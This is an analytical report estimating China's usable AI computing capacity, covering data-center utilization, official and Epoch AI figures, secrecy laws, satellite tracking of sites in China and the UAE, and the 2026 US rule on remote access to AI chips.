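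Alternatively, CAICT may have counted only data centers connected to a particular government platform. Either way, an analyst shouldn't apply the 36.8 percent figure to all of China's AI chips. Unreserved computing capacity is probably idle more often than a cluster that a company bought for its own models.

### Surplus or shortage

While some centers look for customers, large Chinese technology companies complain that they can't get enough computing. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors that almost no chip in the company's cloud servers was idle, according to Huxiu. He may have been counting every rented chip as in use, even if the customer wasn't running anything on it. But Alibaba has kept buying chips, which it would have little reason to do if it had many to spare.

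Supply figures also suggest a shortage. Huxiu estimates that SMIC's advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese chips is at least 4.2 million. DeepSeek also wanted Chinese officials to press Huawei for faster deliveries. IDC and Inspur's *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026) forecasts that suppliers will be able to meet 71 percent of worldwide AI computing demand in 2027, down from 79 percent in 2024. Inspur sells servers and benefits from forecasts of scarcity, but its research institute also produced the estimate that Chinese AI centers are only 30 percent used.

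Data centers can sit idle during a computing shortage if their chips are not the ones customers want. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced capacity alongside underused lower-tier capacity, and attributes the mismatch to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. A developer who has written software for Nvidia chips has to adapt and test it before running it on Chinese chips. Guancha points out that this engineering can cost more than the developer saves on cheaper computing.

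Government-backed centers are more exposed to this problem. Che Pan reports that many had tacit orders to favor Chinese chips, and that chips of different brands are hard to combine, especially in clusters of more than 10,000. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said in 2024 that Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models, though developers have since adapted many more models to them. American chips can also be in surplus. The surplus GPUs that Xiao Li described came from a trade in Nvidia hardware, while Huawei can't make its newest chips fast enough to meet demand.

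Zheng also cites mismatches between supply and demand in size, time and place. Training needs large clusters, whereas many inference customers want only a few chips. Demand peaks at certain hours, and sellers don't even it out by offering lower prices at other times. Cheap power is often found in places with few customers, while the places that have customers are short of power. Some idleness is unavoidable, because a company that runs a popular chatbot needs enough chips for its busiest hour and will have too many at night.

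Distance alone is a weaker explanation for idle western data centers than it seems. CAICT reports that chatbots that need quick responses typically have a limit of 50 milliseconds, and that data can already travel between most national computing hubs within 20 milliseconds. Computing takes up some of the remaining time, but a western data center can still serve many applications. DeepSeek plans to use its site in Ulanqab for inference. A remote center with skilled staff and good connections is in a much better position than one with only cheap electricity.

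The evidence for 2026 therefore points more to a shortage of large, well-run clusters and a surplus of small or badly run ones than to a general glut. A general glut better describes early 2025, when chip prices were falling and would-be model developers were closing. But many of the people who now report a shortage sell computing, including Xie, who claimed that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. None of them has published figures showing how many chips are in each kind of cluster.

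### Why local governments keep building

Huxiu attributes the empty racks to the way China rewards local officials. The central government wants the country to be self-sufficient in computing, but this is hard to measure in a single city, so local officials report investment, racks, petaflops and completed projects. Companies judge a center by the card-hours it sells, its reliability and its cost per million tokens processed, but a center can meet all the officials' targets without having any customers.

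Officials can also reach some of those targets before anyone buys a chip. Huxiu reports that work began in July 2026 on a 5.1 billion yuan data center in Qingyang, Gansu. Its first phase has 8,860 racks, designed for 100,000 chips. The investment comes to 51,000 yuan (about $7,500) per chip, compared with more than $55,000 per chip based on Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, so the Qingyang budget probably covers the buildings and power supply but few of the chips.

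A data center is also useful to a local government as an asset. Guancha explains that it goes on the balance sheet of a state-owned company, helps that company obtain policy funding and bank loans, and attracts other investors. Guancha compares this to property development, where builders hope that tenants will follow. The approach seems riskier for data centers because AI chips soon become outdated, while an empty office building keeps much of its value for years. Many of the owners are local financing companies already heavily in debt.

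Competition between cities adds to the pressure. Huxiu cites a count of 119 cities that named AI in their plans for the next five years. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a 1.5 billion yuan computing center. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Che Pan that provincial governments gave little thought to how a center would operate once it was finished. Some private investors mainly wanted subsidies, state loans or cheap electricity to resell.

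### Beijing's response

The central government now tells local officials to build according to need. MIIT said at its July 2026 press conference that it would steer large facilities toward the national hubs and help small businesses use computing, China Electronics News reported. The ministry is also preparing a "computing supermarket" (算力超市) and standards for computing services and their prices. CAICT has urged local governments not to rush in together and duplicate one another's projects. These measures discourage waste but do not remove the incentives to build.

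Some cities subsidize customers as well. Hohhot, the regional capital near Horinger, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, according to China Information News. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 420 H100s for a year. The city reports AI capacity equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, so the vouchers could pay for only 0.35 percent of it. The vouchers would cover more if customers paid part of the price, but they still could not fill many empty data centers.

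Others try to match buyers with idle chips through trading platforms. CAICT describes one in Wuxi, in eastern China, that offered 3,555 petaflops from 20 data centers and had sold 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies. If all that capacity were H100s rented at $2 an hour, a year's rent would be about 430 million yuan. The platform's sales come to 6 percent of that, though CAICT doesn't give the period they cover, and the centers may also sell computing directly. A similar platform in Shanghai offers capacity from as far away as Karamay, in Xinjiang.

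The platforms give officials information that outsiders lack. Shanghai's data and communications authorities (2026) require suppliers that join the city's platform to report the type and amount of computing they have. TMTPost's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration's own platform monitored 1.45 million petaflops in July 2026, or 59 percent of national AI capacity. ITHome reported a higher figure from Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory. He told a conference that 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a live database that shows each center's operating status. The government could probably publish a utilization rate for most of the country's AI chips, but it publishes the rack-up rate.

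Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the think tank RAND, told Chen that the Chinese government might see underused data centers as "a necessary evil" on the way to greater capability. He expected the government to transfer them to more competent operators. If it does, chips that are idle today could become useful without new construction.

### What an outside observer can see

Observers rely on indirect signs to judge whether the servers at a particular site are doing useful work, because neither satellite images nor published electricity data can show this. A listed operator's accounts may show little revenue for the number of chips it claims to own, and a center that offers used GPUs for sale probably has more than it needs. Job advertisements and visits can show that a site is active, but not how busy it is.

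Rental prices can indicate whether chips are idle across the market as a whole, because owners with many good chips standing idle would probably cut their prices. The research firm SMM launched an index of rental prices for different GPU models in November 2026, according to Yicai Global, so observers can now follow the price gap between advanced and older chips. Such an index covers only the rented part of the supply, about 5 percent by Xie's estimate, and would omit chips that a state-owned center installed but never offered for rent.

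### How much computing is usable

An estimate of China's usable computing should be reduced for idle capacity only if it includes that capacity. MIIT's total appears to count installed chips, so multiplying it by the 71.4 percent rack-up rate would remove chips that exist. Epoch AI already reduced its Horinger figure for empty racks, so an analyst shouldn't reduce it again.

An analyst needs the effective utilization to estimate how much work the chips do. The official total for September 2026 is equivalent to about 2.62 million H100s. The table shows how many constantly busy H100s would do the same work.

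| Assumed share in use | Basis | Equivalent H100s at work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ChinaTalk's assumption | 0.52 million |
| 30% | Inspur's average | 0.79 million |
| 36.8% | CAICT's card-hours | 0.96 million |
| 60% | The average chip in the example above | 1.57 million |

The highest of the four shares is three times the lowest. This gap is wider than the one between the official total and the count of chip sales. None of the four shares comes from a representative measurement of China's chips.

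Comparisons with American capacity should discount the American figure too, because American chips also wait for data, break down and stand idle at night. If effective utilization were 45 percent for American chips and 30 percent for Chinese ones, installed capacity would overstate China's useful computing relative to America's by a factor of only 1.5. Discounting the Chinese figure to 30 percent while leaving the American one at 100 percent would exaggerate the gap more than twofold.

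Idle chips should stay in the total for some estimates, such as how much computing a government could use in an emergency. It could take over underused centers and have their chips working long before it could build new ones. CAICT considers a cluster of at least 10,000 chips necessary for training a large foundation model, but finds small local centers suitable for fine-tuning smaller models and running finished ones. A hundred half-idle centers with 1,000 chips each could therefore answer many chatbot queries but could not replace one large training cluster.

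Better networks may weaken this limit. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart at more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster, and that China Mobile reached 98 percent in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model. But both carriers run their own fast networks, and it would be much harder to combine centers that belong to different local governments and use different chips.

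Utilization can also change faster than the number of chips. If China raised utilization from 30 to 60 percent through better software and scheduling, it would get twice as much computing from the same data centers. Observers would not see the increase in chip sales or satellite images of the buildings, although electricity use would probably rise.

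## How secrecy and missing data limit the estimates

In China, large data centers are harder to keep secret than what is inside them. Even so, the three Chinese campuses with published Epoch AI figures account for less than a tenth of the country's official AI capacity, and the estimates of their chips rest mostly on assumptions. Finding more sites would reduce some errors, but not those caused by an assumption that all the site estimates share.

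### Laws and access

Since 2021, three laws have made it riskier to give information about China to foreigners. The Data Security Law, which took effect on September 1, 2021, requires officials to classify data by its importance to the state and forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without approval. On July 1, 2023, a revised Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data "related to national security and interests," a phrase the law doesn't define. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 1, 2024, added rules on "work secrets," which aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked.

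None of these laws singles out AI data centers. An engineer who gets a call from a foreign analyst about Ascend deliveries has to guess whether answering is legal, and saying nothing is safer.

The best-known enforcement cases come from other fields. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. That May, state security officers searched offices of Capvision, which arranged paid conversations between investors and industry experts. Neither case is known to have concerned AI data centers, but analysts who study chip production use the same methods.

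Foreigners also lost access to some databases in 2023. The financial data company Wind stopped giving some overseas customers information from company registries. That April, the academic database CNKI suspended foreign access to its statistical yearbooks, theses and conference papers. Provincial yearbooks contain energy and industry figures that could help an analyst check local claims about computing. In August 2023, the national statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment figures after the rate reached a record, then resumed in January 2024 with a new method. Officials have so far kept publishing AI capacity figures, with a new total for every quarter from the end of 2025 to September 2026.

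There is less direct evidence of secrecy about computing itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) withheld its method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites cited in public reports had previously been redacted or replaced with malware. Chinese institutions stopped submitting machines to the TOP500. Bloomberg's reporters met refusals and had interviews canceled in Xinjiang, but SemiAnalysis staff toured a campus in Ulanqab in 2026, so access seems to depend on whether the developer wants visitors.

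These cases show that information about computing has become harder to get, but they don't show that the new laws are the reason. Pilz and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to US sanctions. The United States put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium, as well as several national supercomputing centers, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. An institution that announced a fast machine therefore risked losing its suppliers. The chip controls that began in October 2022 gave companies another reason to stay silent, especially if they had smuggled chips.

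### What the databases could not record

Pilz and several of his coauthors worked with Epoch AI. Their study covered about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, which they estimated had 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They ran automated Google searches for successive 12-day periods, which turned up more than 20,000 web pages and about 2,500 possible systems. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

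Even with those analysts, the Chinese records had gaps. Official announcements often omitted the type and number of chips, or gave a speed without the number format. Some sources reported only the number of server racks, and others gave one total for a computing zone with several campuses. The Horinger New Area, for instance, reports 143 EFLOPS across 62 computing centers. Recording that total as a single supercomputer would give it a capacity of about 145,000 H100e, nearly 80 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus there.

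The researchers compared their total with the market-research firm IDC's estimate of China's 16-bit computing capacity to see how much of the country they had covered.

| End of year | Chinese systems in the dataset, EFLOPS | IDC's total for China, EFLOPS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

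The dataset is a poor guide to growth because its coverage doubled in 2024. Its Chinese total grew 3.5-fold that year, partly because of better coverage, while IDC's grew 1.7-fold.

Uneven coverage also affects comparisons between countries. China had 15 percent of the capacity in the dataset and the United States about 75 percent. China's true share would be 7.5 percent if the researchers had found 20 percent of its capacity but only 10 percent of the world's, and 30 percent if those two rates were reversed. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* gives this view some support, estimating from customs records and Chinese production that about 10 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China.

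The dataset is much less representative of individual chip models. It includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s that Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 1.5 percent of the A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed for China and sold there legally. It includes no H20s, because the researchers left out about 30,000 that DeepSeek probably owned but might have spread over several sites. Part of the difference comes from the search terms, which included "H100 cluster" but no equivalent for the versions designed for China. Companies also had reasons to keep quiet about chips they had bought legally. ByteDance reportedly had 310,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation at the end of 2024, but the dataset includes 8,000 of them.

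To protect its sources, Epoch AI keeps its original records of systems in China and Hong Kong private. In the public version of the dataset, it removed the systems' names and links and rounded their values to one significant figure. A cluster of 14,900 chips would appear as 10,000 and one of 15,100 as 20,000. The rounding errors mostly cancel out over many systems, but without names and links, readers can't trace a claim to its source, spot a duplicate or look for the building in a satellite image.

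Epoch AI has since retired that dataset. Its newer database names Chinese campuses and describes dated satellite images of them, perhaps because nobody in China can delete images that foreign satellite companies have already sold.

A broader survey had even less success with China. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data-center projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. They could not identify the operators of 53 percent of the projects. They warn that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, which leaves gaps in the data, especially for China.

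Among the projects with reported AI uses in the researchers' data, Chinese companies operated 6 percent by number but 0 percent by investment value. China obviously spent more than nothing on AI data centers, so the Chinese projects probably had no published budgets and added nothing to the investment total. The researchers had also begun by asking an AI search tool, in English, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects," a phrase that doesn't suit a private company's commercial campus.

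### Three Chinese sites out of 86

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the group's list of AI data centers launched with 13 large sites, all in the US, that held about 15 percent of the computing capacity chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the list had grown to 86 sites, three of them Chinese. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the list, cautions that the list reflects what researchers can verify from open sources, not where companies build. The count has since risen to 99, and at least four Chinese campuses now have entries: Huawei's in Horinger and Wuhu, VNET's in Ulanqab and Alibaba's in Zhangbei.

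Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese campuses other than Wuhu have about 236,000 H100e. That is 9 percent of the official Chinese total for September 2026. Including Wuhu would raise the share to about 12 percent if it matches Horinger. Epoch AI puts its worldwide coverage at 46 percent. Without Wuhu, the Chinese campuses make up less than 2 percent of the 13.9 million H100e that Globaïa's copy of the list shows worldwide in September. If the customs-based figure of 10 percent is right, a reader who relied on the list would underestimate China's share of the world's AI capacity about sixfold.

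Large sites with a lot of cooling equipment are easier to find at every step of the search. A campus that costs billions of dollars attracts news coverage, which gives researchers a county or city to search. They can then tell it from nearby warehouses by its cleared land and long rows of cooling units. Epoch AI also looks for big sites first, since each one adds more to its coverage, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. A converted telecom building with a few thousand chips may get no news coverage and show no visible change to its roof.

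Epoch AI's database also generally includes only sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT power when finished, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at Horinger, 100 MW would run some 66,000 Ascend chips, while a cluster of 10,000 would need only 15 MW. Chinese officials count 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, and many of them could be well under the threshold.

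This explains how three listed sites can be consistent with the count of more than 250 built or announced AI data centers that Strider and SCSP took from a Chinese institute. It also means that the listed sites are much larger than average. Dividing the official total for June 2026 by the roughly 500 centers that Huxiu reports in use gives about 4,400 H100e per center, while the three campuses average 79,000. Multiplying that 79,000 average by the number of centers would give about 39 million H100e, or 18 times the official total.

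The same caution applies to judging how well data centers run. Huawei and Alibaba have customers and engineers that a small local government center lacks, so observers can infer little about a half-empty center elsewhere from a busy campus in Horinger.

### How much of Huawei's output the sites explain

Coverage can also be measured against chip sales. Epoch AI's estimates put 113,000 Ascend chips at Horinger, all but 8,000 of them 910Cs, and imply another 162,000 910Cs at VNET's campus in Ulanqab. Of the roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, the two campuses would therefore account for:

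(113,000 + 162,000) ÷ 1,507,000 ≈ 18 percent

The third building at Horinger opened in August and could contain chips that Huawei sold in April, so the sales figures stop a little too early. Other assumptions affect the estimates more than this cutoff does.

| Sites counted | Huawei chips | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger only | 113,000 | 7.5% |
| Horinger and VNET Ulanqab | 275,000 | 18% |
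| The same, with Horinger's power per chip and rack occupancy applied to VNET | about 221,000 | 15% |
| Horinger, VNET and Wuhu, if Wuhu has as many chips as Horinger | about 388,000 | 26% |

The last row is only an illustration. Cottier and Bye consider Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they give no chip count for it. If VNET's tenant uses Nvidia chips instead, the share falls to Horinger's 7.5 percent. Measured in H100e rather than chips, the 18 percent becomes about 23 percent, because nearly all the chips assigned to these two campuses are the faster 910Cs.

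So between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the Ascend chips Huawei has sold are somewhere else. Some are probably at other large campuses, many in clusters too small for Epoch AI's list, and some in warehouses.

A different sales estimate changes the result less than one might expect. Patel and colleagues estimate combined shipments for 2024 and 2025 at 1.31 million, of which the two campuses would have used 21 percent.

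However, the calculation is partly circular. Epoch AI used its sales estimates to choose the type of chip in each Horinger building, and the type determines how many chips the building's power can run. Dividing that number by total sales uses the same sales data twice. Epoch AI's choice of the 910C for VNET, based on what was available at the time, has the same weakness. Only the power estimate, which comes from cooling equipment, is independent.

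The US Commerce Department forecast that China would produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei alone. If the department had been right, Huawei would have sold about 900,000 Ascend chips in total by March 2026, and the two campuses would have used 30 percent of them. The campuses would also have needed 267,000 910Cs, more than the department forecast for all Chinese AI chips in 2025. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the forecast than it appears, because Epoch AI assumed the campuses had 910Cs on the basis of its own sales estimates, which implied that Huawei had plenty. Nobody has published a sighting of those chips.

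The comparison can still expose a large contradiction. About seven campuses the size of these two would use all of the 907,000 910C chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March. If analysts found ten, they would have to conclude that Huawei had sold more chips than estimated or that some of the buildings contained something else. Two or three campuses would use less than half of the chips, so finding that many does little to test the estimate.

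To check these estimates independently, analysts need a chip count that comes from neither sales nor cooling, such as one from a delivery contract or a photograph of the server hall. The closest available figure at Horinger is the reported capacity of the unfinished Building 6, which is 100,000 accelerator cards. Once the building opens, analysts could compare that figure with an estimate based on its cooling equipment.

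### Errors that more sites would not fix

Some errors partly cancel when analysts add up many sites. The cooling model estimates a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, and it may be too high at one site and too low at the next. If the errors at ten campuses of similar size were independent, the estimate of their combined power would have an 80 percent chance of being within about 11 percent of the truth. Errors in individual start dates partly cancel in the same way.

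Adding more sites doesn't reduce an error that affects every site in the same direction. Epoch AI appears to allow about 1,560 watts for each 910C at Horinger and 1,360 at VNET's campus. If the lower figure is right and analysts use the higher one everywhere, their total chip count will be 13 percent too low however many sites they include, even though it will look more precise as they add sites.

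Assumptions about which chips a site uses probably create a larger shared bias. When analysts don't know what a building contains, they tend to assume chips that its owner could have bought openly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing capacity. Yet Epoch AI assigns none of them to Horinger, Ulanqab or Zhangbei, where it assumes Huawei chips or H20s. Each assumption is reasonable, but applying the same reasoning to every Chinese site would leave smuggled chips out of the site estimates altogether, however many sites the list covered.

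The site estimates also share a bias with the official statistics. Epoch AI reduces its estimate of Horinger's capacity using a reported occupancy rate for the whole district, and the national totals rely partly on reports from operators and local governments. If people in Horinger exaggerate how full their racks are, they could inflate both figures and make them seem to confirm each other.

Some sources borrow data from others. ChinaTalk takes chip figures from Epoch AI, Globaïa's chart uses only Epoch AI's numbers, and Pilz and colleagues took a few entries from Richardson's project. These sources may agree because they are right, or because one repeated another's mistake.

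The best check on these estimates is a record kept by a party with different interests. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though traders may also have had innocent reasons to declare goods differently in the two countries. The comparison doesn't rely on assumptions about cooling equipment, Huawei's sales or the contents of any building, so its errors should be largely independent of those in the site estimates.

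### What still gets published

Secrecy distorts the estimates less than it could because local officials in China want credit for their data centers. Xinjiang's government has publicized a center of 24,000 petaflops, and Tom's Hardware reports that officials there offer discounts to attract investors. VNET announced a signing ceremony with Ulanqab's city government in March 2024, the same month that satellite images showed workers clearing the land. Epoch AI dated Huawei's Building 2 at Horinger using a local government announcement, which described the completion filing as "a critical step toward the project's entry into operation."

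The 2025 study also found that secrecy limited its data less than one might expect. Pilz and colleagues added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024, and their coverage of China never fell below 10 percent of IDC's total. They could match about two-thirds of the largest Chinese training runs to a plausible supercomputer, compared with about half of the largest runs worldwide. American companies also keep information secret, and the dataset included none of the 200,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business reportedly acquired in 2024 and less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips.

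This is a good reply to the claim that outsiders know almost nothing about China's data centers, but a weaker one on which chips they hold. An official gains by announcing a site's location, investment and petaflops, and has some reason to exaggerate them. A company gains little by announcing that it uses Nvidia chips, and could lose its supply by doing so. Published information is therefore most complete on where a data center is and how large its backers say it will be, and least complete on whose chips it contains, which is what the export controls are about.

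## Other restricted jurisdictions and Chinese use of computing abroad

Observers can often document data-center construction better in other countries than in China. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), free satellite images were enough to contradict a developer's account of its progress. In Southeast Asia, it is harder to determine how much of the computing Chinese companies use remotely, because images of buildings don't show this. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 depends on that information.

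### Khazna's data center in Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, the largest data-center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced plans for the region's biggest data center, in the emirate of Ajman. The plans called for 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total, on 100,000 square meters. FAS followed the construction from May 2024 to November 2025 using only free images, which were sharp Airbus pictures from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images in which each pixel is ten meters across.

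The study divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, cooling and electrical installation, and commissioning. It then compares the visible stage with Khazna's announcements.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Visible in the images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Ground broken; operational by the third quarter of 2025 | Outline of the site and the start of a road |
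| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations |
| August 2025 | – | Steel frame nearly complete at best |
| November 2025 | – | Roof well advanced |

The October 2024 claim was accurate, but the claim about steel structures almost certainly wasn't. Khazna made the steel claim 18 days after the April image, which leaves a little room for doubt, but images from late May and June show workers still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

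Khazna's first start date was also unrealistic. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the company promised this one within 15. The promised start fits that schedule only if Khazna was counting from mid-2024, because 15 months from the announcement would have been January 2026, after the promised start. The later target of December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement, which is within the normal range. An analyst who relied on the first date would have counted 100 MW as operational more than a year too early.

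The study did not establish Ajman's actual capacity. FAS didn't apply Epoch AI's cooling model there, so the 100 MW is Khazna's own figure. FAS also couldn't identify the chips or the customers. If the 100 MW is IT power, the building could hold about 117,000 H100e with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, but only about 48,000 with hardware like Huawei's at Horinger.

FAS suggests looking at overhead images taken before the roof goes on, which may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned, and at thermal images, which might show whether a finished building is giving off heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

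### Chip licenses for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in Country Group D:4, so exporters need a US license to send them advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restored this requirement. The rule's exemption for US-headquartered buyers covers only Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries, so an American cloud company would generally need a license to equip a data center in the Gulf.

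FAS notes that the US Commerce Department decided in November 2025 to allow exports of advanced chips to the UAE, and the department approved sales to the Saudi company Humain the same month. An observer with a complete inventory of the chips in Ajman would therefore still need to see the license and its conditions to tell whether Khazna or its tenants had them legally.

License requirements can also depend on who operates a data center. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Saudi Arabia. A chip that an American company is allowed to use there could need a separate license if a Chinese company wants it.

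### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Much of the computing that Chinese companies use abroad is in Malaysia, especially Johor, the state next to Singapore. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Planning records, the electricity utility and listed operators provide more information about data centers there than observers usually get in China.

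Satellite methods should work in Malaysia as well. Cooling towers are clearly visible in a free image of AirTrunk's data center in Iskandar Puteri, Johor, which FAS uses as an example. But clouds are a bigger obstacle in tropical Malaysia than in Inner Mongolia, so analysts may wait longer for a usable image.

As in China, outside observers struggle to find out who uses the chips. Public records usually identify the landlord but rarely the customer, who may be in Beijing, running software on the servers remotely.

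Investment figures are a poor guide to how many chips Chinese companies use in Johor. Huxiu puts total investment in computing there at $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing and more than $2.1 billion from ByteDance, but gives no sources for these numbers. Even if they are right, the capacity they imply depends on how much of the money goes to chips. A third of $49 billion is about $16 billion, which would pay for some 430 MW at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At Jinko Power's budget for its site in Ningxia, which can't include many chips, the same money would pay for 4.5 GW of buildings. Chinese investors may also rent space to other companies, while Chinese AI developers rent from Malaysian landlords.

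Richardson and colleagues found American and Chinese operators together in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Probably because of gaps in the data, their list omits Malaysia, where American and Chinese cloud companies both operate. Even a complete list of operators by nationality would not identify their customers.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about one million H100e abroad, over a third of all the computing it attributes to them. This is the most useful figure because it measures computing rather than investment. That much computing would need about 850 MW of IT power with hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, and more with older chips. The estimate covers every foreign country, so it can't be used as a figure for Johor.

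*Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that giant data centers from Johor to Senawang, farther north, have become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies.

Chips that Chinese companies use abroad are easy to confuse with chips smuggled into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Those chips are in addition to the capacity that Chinese companies use abroad. If they delivered as much computing per watt as Colossus 2, they would amount to about 1.8 million H100e, which is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. The difference could be because the chips are less efficient than that or because the 1.5 GW includes another year of smuggling.

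Some Chinese companies may also own chips abroad through subsidiaries. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced that January. Quartz (2026) reports that this decision raised the question of whether Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia then bought Blackwell chips without a license. BIS maintained that such sales had required a license since 2023, and said so in formal guidance in May 2026. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips exporters sold to these subsidiaries in the intervening year.

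Those chips may still be in use. The guidance allows "bona fide" data-center operators to keep running and servicing them until further notice, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define the term.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, US controls generally covered shipping a chip but not using it from another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not apply to selling computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) calls this a loophole, while Parekh argues that it was mostly a choice the US government had made for good reasons.

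BIS issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center supplying significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

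"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits, this is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 Nvidia B200s would also reach the limit, so a customer would need little more than four GB200 NVL72 cabinets.

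Operators must add up the computing they provide across "linked" data centers, meaning ones that share resources and balance work over a network as a single system. The rule also applies if the customer changes after the chips arrive. For example, a Malaysian data center that buys chips to serve local banks needs a license before switching more than the permitted amount of computing to a Chinese AI developer. Data centers that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Without one, they must stop serving those customers or face future export restrictions.

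There is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The rule's separate license requirement for Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries applies no matter who the data center's customers are.

### Whether outsiders can detect violations

| Fact the rule depends on | Useful outside evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
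| The site has controlled chips | Company filings, customs records | Often the model and number |
| One customer gets more than 12 million TPP | The building's total capacity | The customer's share |
| Several sites are linked | Their owners and locations | How the operator runs its network |
| The customer's parent is Chinese | Company registries | Often the customer's name |
| The work isn't a commercial recommender | The customer's business | What the chips are running |
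| The seller or operator had "knowledge" | Earlier public reports about the customer | Contracts and private messages |

Satellite images are least useful for determining whether a customer has exceeded the threshold of 760 H100e. With hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, that many need only about 0.65 MW of IT power. One of Ajman's 5 MW halls could support nearly eight times that load, and Epoch AI's power estimate for a 100 MW building can easily be off by 30 MW. Almost any sizable AI data center has enough chips to exceed the threshold, so an observer needs to know how many chips one customer uses.

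Operators could also arrange their sites to stay below the limit. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centers, it would have 7,000 without exceeding the limit at any of them, and it could still use them to run trained models. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

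The exemption for recommenders makes ByteDance especially hard to assess, because TikTok depends on a recommender and the company also develops large AI models. Even proof that ByteDance had rented 50,000 H100s in Johor would not establish a violation without evidence of what the chips were used for.

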